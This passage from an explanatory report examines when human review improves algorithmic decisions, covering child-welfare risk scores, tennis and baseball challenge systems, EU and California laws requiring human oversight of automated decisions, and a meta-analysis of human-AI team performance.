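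Critics also object to the tool's data, which come from records of public benefits, mental health services, jail and earlier child welfare cases. A family that has asked the government for help therefore has a longer record than one that paid for help privately. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated the highest-scoring reports at similar rates in poor and wealthier neighbourhoods, but this doesn't show whether the scores were fair. If poor families get higher scores than they should, screeners who treat equal scores equally will repeat that error in their decisions.

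### Why overruling worked better at the hotline

The screeners could check the score against two sources. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the original records, which still held the correct values for the inputs that appeared as zero in the calculation. A screener who saw several earlier investigations in a family's file had good reason to doubt a score of 5.

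A judge can use the same approach to catch a faulty input, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in Maryland on human errors in sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

Most errors in bail scores, by contrast, occur even though the inputs are correct. A person with a low score commits a crime anyway, or a person with a high score doesn't. No document in the file reveals such an error, so to correct it the judge has to forecast better than the algorithm. The judge's other information, such as an address, a charge sheet or perhaps a few minutes in court, can easily mislead. The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study show that some of it is useful, but most judges in that city would have done better without it.

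The hotline's decision is also only a first step. If a screener overrules a low score, an investigator visits the family and finds out more, so a mistake can be discovered within weeks. When a judge jails someone against the recommendation, there is no similar follow-up to reveal a mistake.

The contrast comes partly from how researchers measured success. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners overruled faulty scores more often than correct ones. Angelova and colleagues applied a harder test by asking whether judges' choices led to less misconduct than the algorithm's would have. Nobody has applied that test to the hotline. It might show that screeners do better than the algorithm when its inputs are wrong and worse when its inputs are right.

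That would favour letting officials freely correct the facts behind a score but requiring a stronger reason to reject its forecast. The hotline's supervisor rule is close to this for the highest scores. A court could ask judges to record which fact the score left out, and later check which of those facts predicted anything. A separate question is whether a defendant is entitled to a judge's own decision, however accurate the score.

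The screeners' skill may also be temporary. Everyone who worked there before August 2016 had learned to judge a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later will do as well, since they may never have needed to read the records closely. The county could find out by hiding the score in some of the new screeners' training cases.

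## Line calls in tennis and baseball where the machine has the last word

Cameras can show within seconds whether a tennis official made a mistake, whereas a judge never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved. Professional tennis and baseball have used such cameras to settle appeals against an official's call, which reverses the usual order in which a machine advises and a person then decides.

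### Challenges in professional tennis

A tennis player who hits the ball outside the lines usually loses the point. Traditionally, up to nine line umpires each watched one line and called balls "out", and a chair umpire could overrule them. In March 2006, a tournament in Florida became the first on the men's tour to let players appeal to Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path using footage from six to ten cameras.

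Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the official was right. A large screen showed the computed landing point to players, officials and the crowd. Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the ball's width.

The result of a successful challenge depended on the original call. If the official had called a ball "in" and Hawk-Eye showed that it was out, the challenger ordinarily won the point. A wrong "out" call was harder to correct because it had already stopped play. The chair umpire had to judge whether the challenger's opponent could have returned the ball, then award the point or have it replayed. Players could also dispute that decision.

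### How officials' errors changed

Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) used Hawk-Eye's records to compare officials' errors in 109 men's matches where players could not challenge calls and 589 where they could. They worked out the officials' original calls from the challenge records and from who won each point.

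Once the machine could overrule them, officials called more of the closest balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

The table gives the unadjusted figures for all balls within 100 mm of a line.

| Errors per 100 close balls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
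|---|---|---|---|
| Without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With challenges, before any correction | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.44 |
| Left uncorrected | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

When calls could be challenged, officials' overall initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower after adjusting for differences between the matches, though this could be due to chance. That is some evidence against the worry that people take less care when a machine can correct them. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

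Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were trying to avoid the error that was more awkward to reverse. The correction rates support this, because challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials who wanted only to be overruled less often would have had a reason to call more balls "out". After a public reversal during a match, officials tended to avoid repeating the same kind of mistake, especially after a mistaken "out" call.

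The explanation is plausible but unproven. Officials may also have learned from the corrections, or felt embarrassed by them. A leading official from the period said nobody had told umpires to call more balls "in". The researchers also compared different tournaments, mostly in different years. When they kept only events they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance.

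### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

Under the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), the umpire still calls every pitch. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and they must do so immediately by tapping their helmet or cap. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any challenge that succeeds. A team that enters an extra inning with none left receives one.

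Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The machine overturned 5,686 calls (54%). Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, compared with 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers.

Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls. The machine overturned 54% of those, or about 1.4% of all calls. Players challenged only the calls they doubted, so the 54% rate does not mean that umpires were wrong about half the time.

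Many other mistakes stood. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, cite a website that put individual umpires' accuracy at 91% to 96% in 2025. If umpires still got 4% to 9% of calls wrong, challenges corrected roughly a sixth to a third of their errors. This estimate is crude because the website may not have judged pitches by the zone that ABS now uses. But Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, also found that players did not challenge many of the calls that the machine would have overturned.

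### When a challenge is a good bet

Some of those calls may have been too unimportant to risk a challenge on. Let *p* be the probability that the call is wrong, *G* the benefit of reversing it, and *V* the value of keeping the challenge for later. A team should challenge if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*V*

If reversing the call is worth four times as much as keeping the challenge, a player needs to be only 20% sure that the umpire is wrong, but if reversing it is worth a quarter as much, the player needs to be 80% sure. The value of keeping a challenge falls towards zero near the end of a game, so even a doubtful challenge makes sense then. Players made more challenges in the ninth inning than in any other but won only 40% of them, compared with 61% in the first three innings.

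Players also make poor choices about when to challenge. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first-inning pitch to Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals, when two runners were on base and his team had both challenges left. The umpire called a third strike, which ended the inning, and Marte did not challenge. Public tracking data placed the pitch outside the strike zone, so a challenge would have given him a walk and loaded the bases.

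Whether a wrong call gets corrected therefore depends partly on skill at appealing. KSL reports an estimate that challenges gained the Cincinnati Reds 16.8 runs over the season and lost Cleveland 13.4. Relying on that skill may be acceptable in a game, where judging when to appeal can be part of the contest. It would be harder to defend in a court or a benefits office, where the people who most need to appeal may be the ones who don't know how.

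Lee and colleagues found that umpires also changed their calls in 2026, moving the zone they called towards the automated one by more than expected from the trend since 2015. After the machine overturned a call, umpires adjusted their calls near that edge of the zone, but the change did not consistently last into their next game. The league introduced challenges and a new definition of the zone at the same time, so the researchers could not separate their effects.

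### Why the league kept its umpires

MLB chose a challenge system over having the machine call every pitch, which South Korea's professional league has done since 2024. MLB tested full automation in lower leagues from 2019 and later compared it with challenges. amNewYork (2025) reports that Commissioner Rob Manfred said players' strong preference for challenges was a key factor in the decision.

According to Wang and colleagues, a league survey in 2024 found the following preferences:

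| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Umpires alone | 38% | 30% |
| Full automation | 8% | 23% |

One reason was a skill called pitch framing, in which a catcher moves subtly while catching a borderline pitch so that the umpire sees it as a strike. Framing would be useless if a machine called every pitch, and players and fans value it as an art, though outsiders may regard it as cheating. Challenges also add a new tactical decision, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that each one added only about 14 seconds to a game in testing.

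So the league kept its umpires for reasons other than greater accuracy. According to league executives, some umpires would have preferred full automation because it would spare them the scrutiny of every call.

### Which strike zone the machine measures

Baseball also had to decide what counts as a strike. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space over the plate, whose top and bottom depend on the batter's stance. The machine instead uses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, reaching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.

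MLB tried a three-dimensional zone in 2019, but players complained about how it judged curveballs. A curveball can drop so sharply that it clips the edge of the zone and counts as a strike under the rulebook, although umpires usually call that pitch a ball. The league switched to a flat zone and moved it back from the front of the plate to match what umpires and players expected. It chose the zone's height limits partly for their effect on strikeouts and walks.

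The machine's measurements contain small errors. Wang and colleagues cite league officials who put the median error at 0.17 inches and were 99% confident of being within 0.48 inches. The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto said that umpires dislike having a call overturned by less than a tenth of an inch. On a call that close, the machine could have overturned a correct call. A binding ruling still ends the argument, and both teams face the same measurement error.

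### Wimbledon after the line judges

In 2025, Wimbledon gave all "out" and "fault" calls to an automated system and removed the line judges it had used for nearly 147 years. Every event on the men's ATP Tour already used automated calling. According to the ATP Tour, the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said that tests at the 2024 tournament had shown the technology was robust enough.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova played Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out. The system made no call because someone had accidentally turned it off on that side of the court. The chair umpire stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

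Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error* reports that the line-calling system had been off for a whole game and missed three calls. The chair umpire made the first two himself, without knowing the system was off. He also saw the third ball land out, but consulted a review official and did not award the point.

In earlier years, a line judge would probably have called the ball out, and if the judge had missed it, a player could have asked for a video check. Wimbledon had removed both safeguards. The Associated Press reports that the umpire had the point replayed because the old review procedure no longer existed. He could see well enough to make the call, but he had no warning that the system was off and no reliable way to settle the point when it failed.

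eNCA's *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder* reports that the club blamed human error and removed the option of turning off ball tracking manually. This should prevent the same accident, but it would not help if a camera or a power supply failed. To handle such a failure, the umpire would need an alert as soon as tracking stopped, clear authority to call the lines until it returned, and regular practice at calling them to keep the skill.

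### What other fields can borrow

Giving the machine the final say is easy to justify in these sports because the machine measures the thing in dispute. Bail scores, by contrast, only predict what someone will do, and a chatbot's diagnosis may take weeks to confirm. Some decisions outside sport resemble line calls, such as whether a car exceeded the speed limit or a prescribed dose exceeds the maximum for a child's weight. A machine could reasonably settle those questions, while a person decides whether the driver had an emergency or the child needs the drug.

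Appeals also work well in tennis because every wrong call hurts a player who is watching and wants it reversed. In bail decisions, a defendant has a reason to appeal against jail, but the future victim of a released defendant cannot appeal against the release. In breast screening, a woman whose cancer was missed does not know there is anything to challenge. An appeal system in either field would catch some kinds of error much more often than others, so it would need random checks as well.

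The change in officials' behaviour is more likely to carry over. Almog and colleagues calculated that if officials had kept their old habits, 10.2 errors per 100 close balls would have remained after the machine's corrections, but the actual figure was 9.0. However, if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the officials' shift towards mistaken "in" calls would have made the system less valuable than that calculation predicted. A hospital that let software reverse doctors' decisions could therefore misjudge the benefit if it looked only at their past mistakes, because doctors might start to avoid whichever decision was most embarrassing to have reversed, even if the opposite mistake was worse for patients.

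How strongly people react to being overruled by software probably depends on how accurate it is. Tennis officials had little reason to dispute a machine that was almost always right about where the ball landed. A doctor overruled by a less reliable program could reasonably blame the program and carry on as before.

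## Laws that require a person to decide

Tennis and baseball authorities could choose for themselves how much to leave to a machine. In lending, employment and health care, legislators have often made that choice, usually by requiring a person to take part in the decision. The American rule on hospital translation, for example, requires a qualified translator to review important texts but does not specify how.

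Other laws describe the person's role in more detail. Some require only that the person be able to disagree with the machine's output, while others require them to check it or make the decision themselves. This difference determines whether quickly clicking "approve" satisfies the law.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as by refusing them a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and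 contest the result.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies could easily avoid it if a clerk's click made a decision partly human. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that they need only set up human review departments to escape the GDPR's protections. But guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

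The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

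The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave the applicant without an explanation, because SCHUFA could claim to have decided nothing and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

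A credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 just because a lender's employee makes the final decision. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", so it is arguable whether the term covers a lender that follows the score in, say, 80% of cases.

When the British government was considering removing its version of Article 22, an article in Prospect argued that the rule should instead prohibit decisions in which an official rubber-stamps a computer's score. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", but it also permits more automated decisions than EU law does.

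### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
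- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure

Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do, but it does not require her to investigate each case or spend a minimum time on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

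The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt some police and border uses. This resembles an independent second opinion, except that both people start from the machine's match.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

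### Discipline and dismissal in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed three laws on 30 September 2026 that set different standards for the person in the decision. One of them, SB 947, covers employers who use software to help discipline or dismiss employees, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on the software. If it relies "primarily" on the output, it must:

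1. have a person corroborate the decision
2. drop the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading
3. tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision
4. describe the employee's own data that the software used, if the employee asks

This duty is stronger than the one in Article 14, because the reviewer has to look for support for the output and not merely be free to object to it. But the reviewer can use the same data that produced the output. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for scanning too few parcels when the scanner was faulty. A reviewer who opens the scan records will see the same low numbers. A witness interview or a supervisor's evaluation might reveal the fault. The statute lists both as possible sources but does not require the employer to use either.

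An earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation whenever the software's output helped with the decision, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947*. The final law applies only where the employer relied primarily on the output, and it doesn't define "primarily". Some summaries make the law sound broader, such as the National Law Review's report that employers must notify employees whenever an automated system played a role.

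The rule on proof strengthens the law. Once someone shows that the employer used such software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to keep a record of each review. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages in court.

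### How AB 1979 changed before it passed

AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers clinicians who use software that helps with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Legislators weakened its main rule several times. The table shows how that rule changed between versions of the bill, based on analyses in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) and California State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026) and the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026).

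| Version in 2026 | Main rule for hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Do not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| Between March and late April | Do not use AI to replace a licensed professional's judgement |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
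| 2 July, and the final law | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |

Suppose software recommends sending a patient home and a doctor clicks "agree" without opening the patient's record. Under the April version, the hospital would have broken the rule because the decision rested solely on the software's output. Under the final law, it probably has not, as long as the doctor could have opened the record and disagreed. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the law as requiring that a provider "exercises" independent judgement, which is closer to the April wording than to the version Newsom signed.

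The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, had wanted to prevent this kind of approval. It argued against letting AI make the substantive decision while the clinician only supervises or signs off. Opponents, including insurers and the software company Epic, objected that they would have to create new audits and paperwork to demonstrate independent judgement. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) urged legislators in May, on behalf of the state's hospitals, to vote no unless they amended the bill. The California Hospital Association was neutral on the version that passed, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

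The final law keeps one firm rule, which bars AI from independently performing a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or instructing unlicensed staff in performing one. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed human being may practise medicine in the state. A service like Utah's prescription pilot would therefore probably be illegal in California once doctors stopped approving each renewal.

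### Arbitrators and generative AI

The third law, SB 574, includes a rule for arbitrators, private judges who decide disputes in place of a court. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

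This is the strictest of the three California laws because it bans delegation even if a person checks the AI's work afterwards. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI arbitrator" that drafts decisions in some construction disputes for a human arbitrator to review. Reed Smith (2026) concluded that an earlier version of the bill would prevent use of this tool in California-based arbitration, and the final law kept the ban on delegation.

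The line between help and delegation is less clear. An article on the legal website Mondaq suggests asking whether the tool supports the arbitrator's work or begins to perform it. On that view, AI could organise the documents. But if an arbitrator reads only an AI summary of 5,000 pages, the software determines what evidence she sees, even though she makes the choice herself. The rule also covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to a program that only produced a score.

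SB 574 sets no specific penalty for arbitrators. Legislators also removed a clause that would have made arbitrators responsible for the whole decision, regardless of how they had used AI.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. In 2023, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that Cigna's software flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match the test or procedure, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described the system as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings.

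Doctors formally made all of those decisions, so a law that required only a human signature would not have changed anything. Two later laws specify more of the review:

- **California SB 1120**, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and their individual circumstances. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored it.
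- **Arizona HB 2175**, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source.

Both laws focus on denials and leave insurers free to let software approve treatment. This makes sense because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without care, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. But neither law sets a minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to infer from records whether a doctor had considered the patient's case.

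### A reviewer who approves 300 recommendations a day

Suppose a reviewer receives 300 recommendations a day from an AI system and approves them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. The table shows how each law would probably apply if she worked in the field it covers. Courts and regulators have not yet applied most of these rules, so the table's entries are interpretations of the legal text.

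| Law | She would probably pass if | She would probably fail if |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | She considers each person's data and can change the result | She sees little except the score and follows it as a matter of routine |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | She understands the system and has the training, authority and support to override it | Her screen has an override button but her manager will not let her use it |
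| SB 947 (discipline and dismissal) | She checks each recommendation against records that support it | She approves recommendations without checking any records |
| AB 1979 (clinical care) | She has a real opportunity to disagree, even if she never does | Her workload or the clinic's rules make disagreement impossible in practice |
| SB 574 (arbitration) | The AI organises the documents and she does the reasoning | The AI drafts the findings and she adopts them |
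| SB 1120 and HB 2175 (insurance) | She reviews each denial individually, or the recommendations are all to approve care | She signs denials in a batch |

Spending 96 seconds on each recommendation can be enough for a narrow task. Radiologists in the German breast screening study took 39 seconds on average to read a low-risk scan. But 96 seconds is too short to read a long medical history or personnel file. Approving all 300 recommendations doesn't prove that the reviewer isn't checking them, because they might all be right.

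AB 1979 is the easiest of these standards to meet. A clinic could argue that nobody stopped the reviewer from taking longer over a case. The Medical Board could reply that a clinic that assigns her 300 complex cases a day is not taking reasonable steps to protect her judgement, but the statute contains no number to support that argument.

Under Article 22, a lender that openly automates its decisions using the contract exception needs a person to review a case only if the applicant asks. If 10 of 300 applicants ask, a reviewer with eight hours has 48 minutes for each. Oddly, those applicants may get a more careful review than they would from a lender that has someone approve every case.

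### Green's objection

Green (2022) surveyed about 40 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate. An agency can point to its human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm works, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

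The California State Assembly's analysis of AB 1979 cites a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients with lung or heart disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI and 76% to 78% of the time with a well-designed model. With a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell to 62%, and explanations of how the AI had reached its output did not solve the problem. The main rule of the final law protects only the ability to disagree with the AI, which the clinicians in this experiment already had.

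People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Screeners at the Allegheny County hotline noticed many risk scores that were too low, and post-editors greatly improved poor Armenian translations. They had something to check the output against, such as a family's records or the English original. Laws that require a human decision rarely address whether the reviewer can make such a check.

The history of AB 1979 lends some support to Green's second step. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the April version and said that licensed professionals already "retain full decision-making authority at all times". The main rule that passed requires little more than that authority. A hospital that already lets its doctors disagree with software may be able to comply without changing anything, and can then tell patients that it meets the state's standard for human judgement.

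That doesn't show that such laws lead organisations to adopt worse systems. To test this, researchers would have to compare which algorithms similar agencies bought with and without an oversight rule, and how carefully they tested them. Oversight laws can also expose a system to outside criticism. The SCHUFA judgment strengthened people's right to an explanation of their credit scores, and under SB 947, some dismissed employees will learn that software was the main basis for the decision.

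### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, which is one of its main purposes in Europe. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated.

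The participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to a summary by the centre's EU Policy Lab (2025). The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though some remained. An earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both findings can be true, because people can follow two systems equally often without following either very closely.

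If a reviewer rejects good and bad recommendations at the same rate, her catch rate equals her false override rate. The override condition from the mole example then implies that she improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. The experiment does not measure this exactly, because a discriminatory system can still give the right recommendation about a particular applicant.

The result supports Green's first step where discrimination is concerned. It is also unsurprising, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. A recommendation to reject one woman may look reasonable, and only a comparison of hundreds of similar men and women reveals that the system scores women lower. An auditor with all the records can make this comparison, unlike a reviewer who sees one application at a time.

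Fixing the system is therefore likely to reduce discrimination more than adding a reviewer. SB 503, another California law from September 2026, takes this approach for clinical software. According to Holland & Knight, developers and health care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify foreseeable biased effects and take reasonable steps to reduce them, and providers must also monitor the software in use.

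The experiment is weaker evidence about what oversight could achieve under better conditions. Participants made their choices in a study, before the AI Act's duties applied to anyone. An employer could give reviewers fairness statistics for the whole system, train them to use the statistics, and tell them when to override a recommendation.

### Duties on time, authority and evidence

Defenders of oversight laws can reply that even if a badly designed duty fails, others may work. The law could also require organisations to give reviewers enough time, the authority to disagree, and evidence they can check.

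Time is the most expensive of these. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, 300 cases take 50 hours, which requires more than six full-time reviewers instead of one. None of the laws above sets a maximum caseload. An early draft of SB 7, a 2025 California bill on automated employment decisions, would have set deadlines instead. According to the draft on LegiPlex, a worker could appeal within 30 days, and the employer had to respond within 14 business days and use a qualified reviewer who evaluated all the evidence. Legislators removed this appeal process before they passed the bill, which Newsom then vetoed. The deadlines would have spared workers a long wait but would not have given the reviewer more time per case. Reviewing only contested decisions would have kept the caseload down, although some workers with good grounds would never have appealed.

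People have little authority over a decision if they can be fired for using it. AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed in September 2026, would have barred retaliation against health workers for relying on clinical software or declining to. Holland & Knight report that it would also have stopped companies that develop or use such software from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden it. Newsom objected that the bill's "solely based on" standard of proof was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care. AB 1979 protects clinicians' judgement, but the veto left it without these protections for clinicians who exercise that judgement.

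More time and authority would not be enough on their own. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had full authority to reject a risk score, and most did worse than the algorithm. Walter (2023) argued that the law should use human overseers only in types of cases where they are proven to prevent harm. He criticised the draft AI Act for ignoring the possibility that overseers make mistakes. The final Act mentions automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and they may be aware of it without being able to resist it.

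Green similarly proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. This would be a heavy burden for a small agency with a simple tool, and a test in one office may not predict how well oversight works in another. But the proposal would place the duty on the organisation that chooses the system and sets the workload, rather than on the reviewer.

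Part of that evidence could come from ordinary records. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who sees 300 a day will see about 6 errors, and if she catches half of them, she will make about 3 corrections. She would have about a 5% chance of making none in a day and less than a one in a million chance of making none in a five-day week. A regulator who found that she had approved every recommendation for a week could reasonably conclude that she was catching fewer than half of the errors, or that the system was much more accurate than 98%. To find out which, the organisation could add cases with known answers to her queue. Including some correct recommendations would also show how often she wrongly changes them.

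## When a human check improves the result

An employer can test one reviewer by slipping cases with known answers into her queue, but it also needs to know which kinds of work a reviewer is likely to improve. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that measure how well the person and the AI each perform alone and how well they perform together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers for such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 106, with 370 separate results.

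### What 106 experiments found

The experiments measured different things, such as the share of correct diagnoses or the quality of a text. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of scores:

*g* = (average with person and AI together − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

A small correction adjusts for experiments with few participants. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 76.4, then *g* is 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

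| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
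| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on which was better. The pair outperformed both when people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, using it improved people's results, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

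One of the pooled studies kept the screen layout, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with AI 90%.

On both tasks, the person and the AI together could have done better than either alone. If their errors were independent, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The results differed because people were better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's on the birds. There, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. On the reviews, where their own accuracy was close to chance, overruling the AI at random in about 9% of cases would have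 lowered accuracy by the same amount as their actual choices did. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

People and AI combined better when they created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between options. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain from creating was not, because only 34 of the results came from creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and somebody then had to choose between the two answers.

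### How far the results carry over

In more than 95% of the AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The analysis therefore provides evidence mainly about AI advice, and little about triage or an independent second opinion.

About 98% of the variation in the experiments' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models and used fairly simple classifiers. Picking the better of two measured scores also tends to favour whichever was lucky in that experiment, which could exaggerate the loss where the person and the AI performed about equally well.

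Later studies mostly fit the same pattern. Radiologists reading lung scans at three centres were more accurate than the AI and improved further with its help. Doctors in the four chatbot trials did worse than the AI on their own and never outperformed it when they used it. Post-editing, which is a creation task, gave better results in Armenian than either people or the AI achieved alone. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, more decisions will fall into the group where a human final say lowered accuracy, unless people also get better at choosing when to override the AI.

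### Why a second judge needs different information

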